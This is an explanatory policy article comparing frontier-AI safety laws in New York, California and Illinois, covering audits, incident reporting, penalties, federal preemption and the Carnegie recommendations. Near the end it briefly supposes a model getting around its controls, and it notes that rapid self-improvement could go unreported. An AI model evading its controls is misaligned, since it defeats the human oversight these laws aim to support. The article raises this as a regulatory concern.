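New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stronger law than SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the version that New York lawmakers passed in 2025 because it required reasonable safeguards and would have stopped developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. That was close to the standard in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced it.

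The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows much of SB 53 almost word for word. It does not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to undergo audits. As in California, developers write their own frameworks, but they must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

New York did more than California to create a regulator. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explained that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. It can consider requiring more reports, such as what a company learned after an incident, and can have developers send it their frameworks. This power concerns reporting and publication, so the office probably could not use it to order audits.

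New York requires large developers to file statements identifying themselves and their main owners, and to pay proportionate shares of the cost of the office's work. The office will publish a list of those that have filed, which will make it harder for a company to decide quietly that the law doesn't apply to it. Illinois has similar rules. In New York, a developer needs the office's agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to tell OES.

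The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California: SB 53 | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are audits compulsory? | No | No | Yes, every year | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, if it wants one | The company, from registered auditors starting in 2029 | The developer | The developer, if it wants one |
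| When do duties begin? | 1 January 2026 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028, register by 1 January 2029 | Company statements on 1 January 2027, audits on 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | None | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for developers | $1 million per violation | None | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Federal preemption

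Congress could end all of these experiments by overriding, or "preempting", state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

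No federal law had displaced SB 53 by 10 November 2026, when Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published their guide to implementing it. They said the federal government was still working through similar questions, and they hoped California's experience would inform its answers.

All three states have prepared for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York can also let developers follow a federal system for reporting incidents if it is at least as strict as their own. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole act by meeting a federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least equivalent to its own. If federal rules copied SB 53 without preempting state law, Illinois would still require its audits.

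Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed copying SB 53 into federal law partly because Congress is slow to amend its laws. California can correct a bad definition the following year, but a mistake in a federal statute might last much longer. Dougherty reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated their state, California and New York account for about 40% of the American AI market. The three states' combined influence could make a federal law less urgent, or give companies more reason to lobby for one.

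### Did the evidence move lawmakers?

The working group hoped that disclosures would lead to better laws, and the laws became stricter in 2026. But there is little sign that disclosures under SB 53 were the reason. SB 813 and AB 1405 were before the California Legislature in 2025, and Illinois and Michigan legislators had proposed mandatory audits before SB 53 took effect. These proposals came from doubts about disclosure more than from anything developers had disclosed.

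The text of SB 53 has had a clearer influence than the information the law has produced. New York's legislators copied California's finding, taken from the working group, that a "robust and transparent evidence environment" can protect consumers while drawing on industry's expertise. McNerney's comment suggests that growing public concern about AI helped SB 813, but does not connect the bill to a particular incident or report.

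It may simply be too early to expect more. The first official reports under SB 53 are due on 1 January 2027:

- OES will report to the Legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.
- The attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports.
- The Department of Technology will recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

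A plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, is due on the same day if the Legislature has provided money for it.

The first two reports will contain only anonymized, combined information, which may be of little use when so few companies are covered. A count of zero incidents would be especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that a developer had failed to report one.

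The Department of Technology's report could lead to more direct changes. The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the law covers, one of the tests the working group recommended for any threshold. It also has to check that the definition still captures the most capable models. If developers learn to build these with less computing power, one could fall below 10²⁶ operations, and its developer would have no duties under SB 53 for that model.

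### The Carnegie recommendations

California officials have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports need attention first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argued that these early choices would shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in those decisions. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic; Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, works at OpenAI; and Michael Chen, one of the writers, has joined OES, which receives the incident reports. The paper discloses all three moves and says they had finished their work on it before moving. Their experience probably made the advice more practical, but two of the regulated companies now employ people who helped write it.

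The paper doesn't treat SB 53 as sufficient and calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to do this by setting standards for auditors, but standards alone won't give auditors access to a developer that doesn't want to be audited.

It also urges the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The simplest way would be to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include dangerous near misses, such as a model getting around its controls without deceiving or injuring anyone. These reports could stay confidential, as incident reports already do.

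Finally, California would have to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. SB 53 requires developers to consider the risks of using models internally, but only risks that could lead to the kinds of catastrophe it defines. A developer could double its pace of progress without having to report a critical safety incident, and OES might learn of the speedup only from the developer's own summaries.
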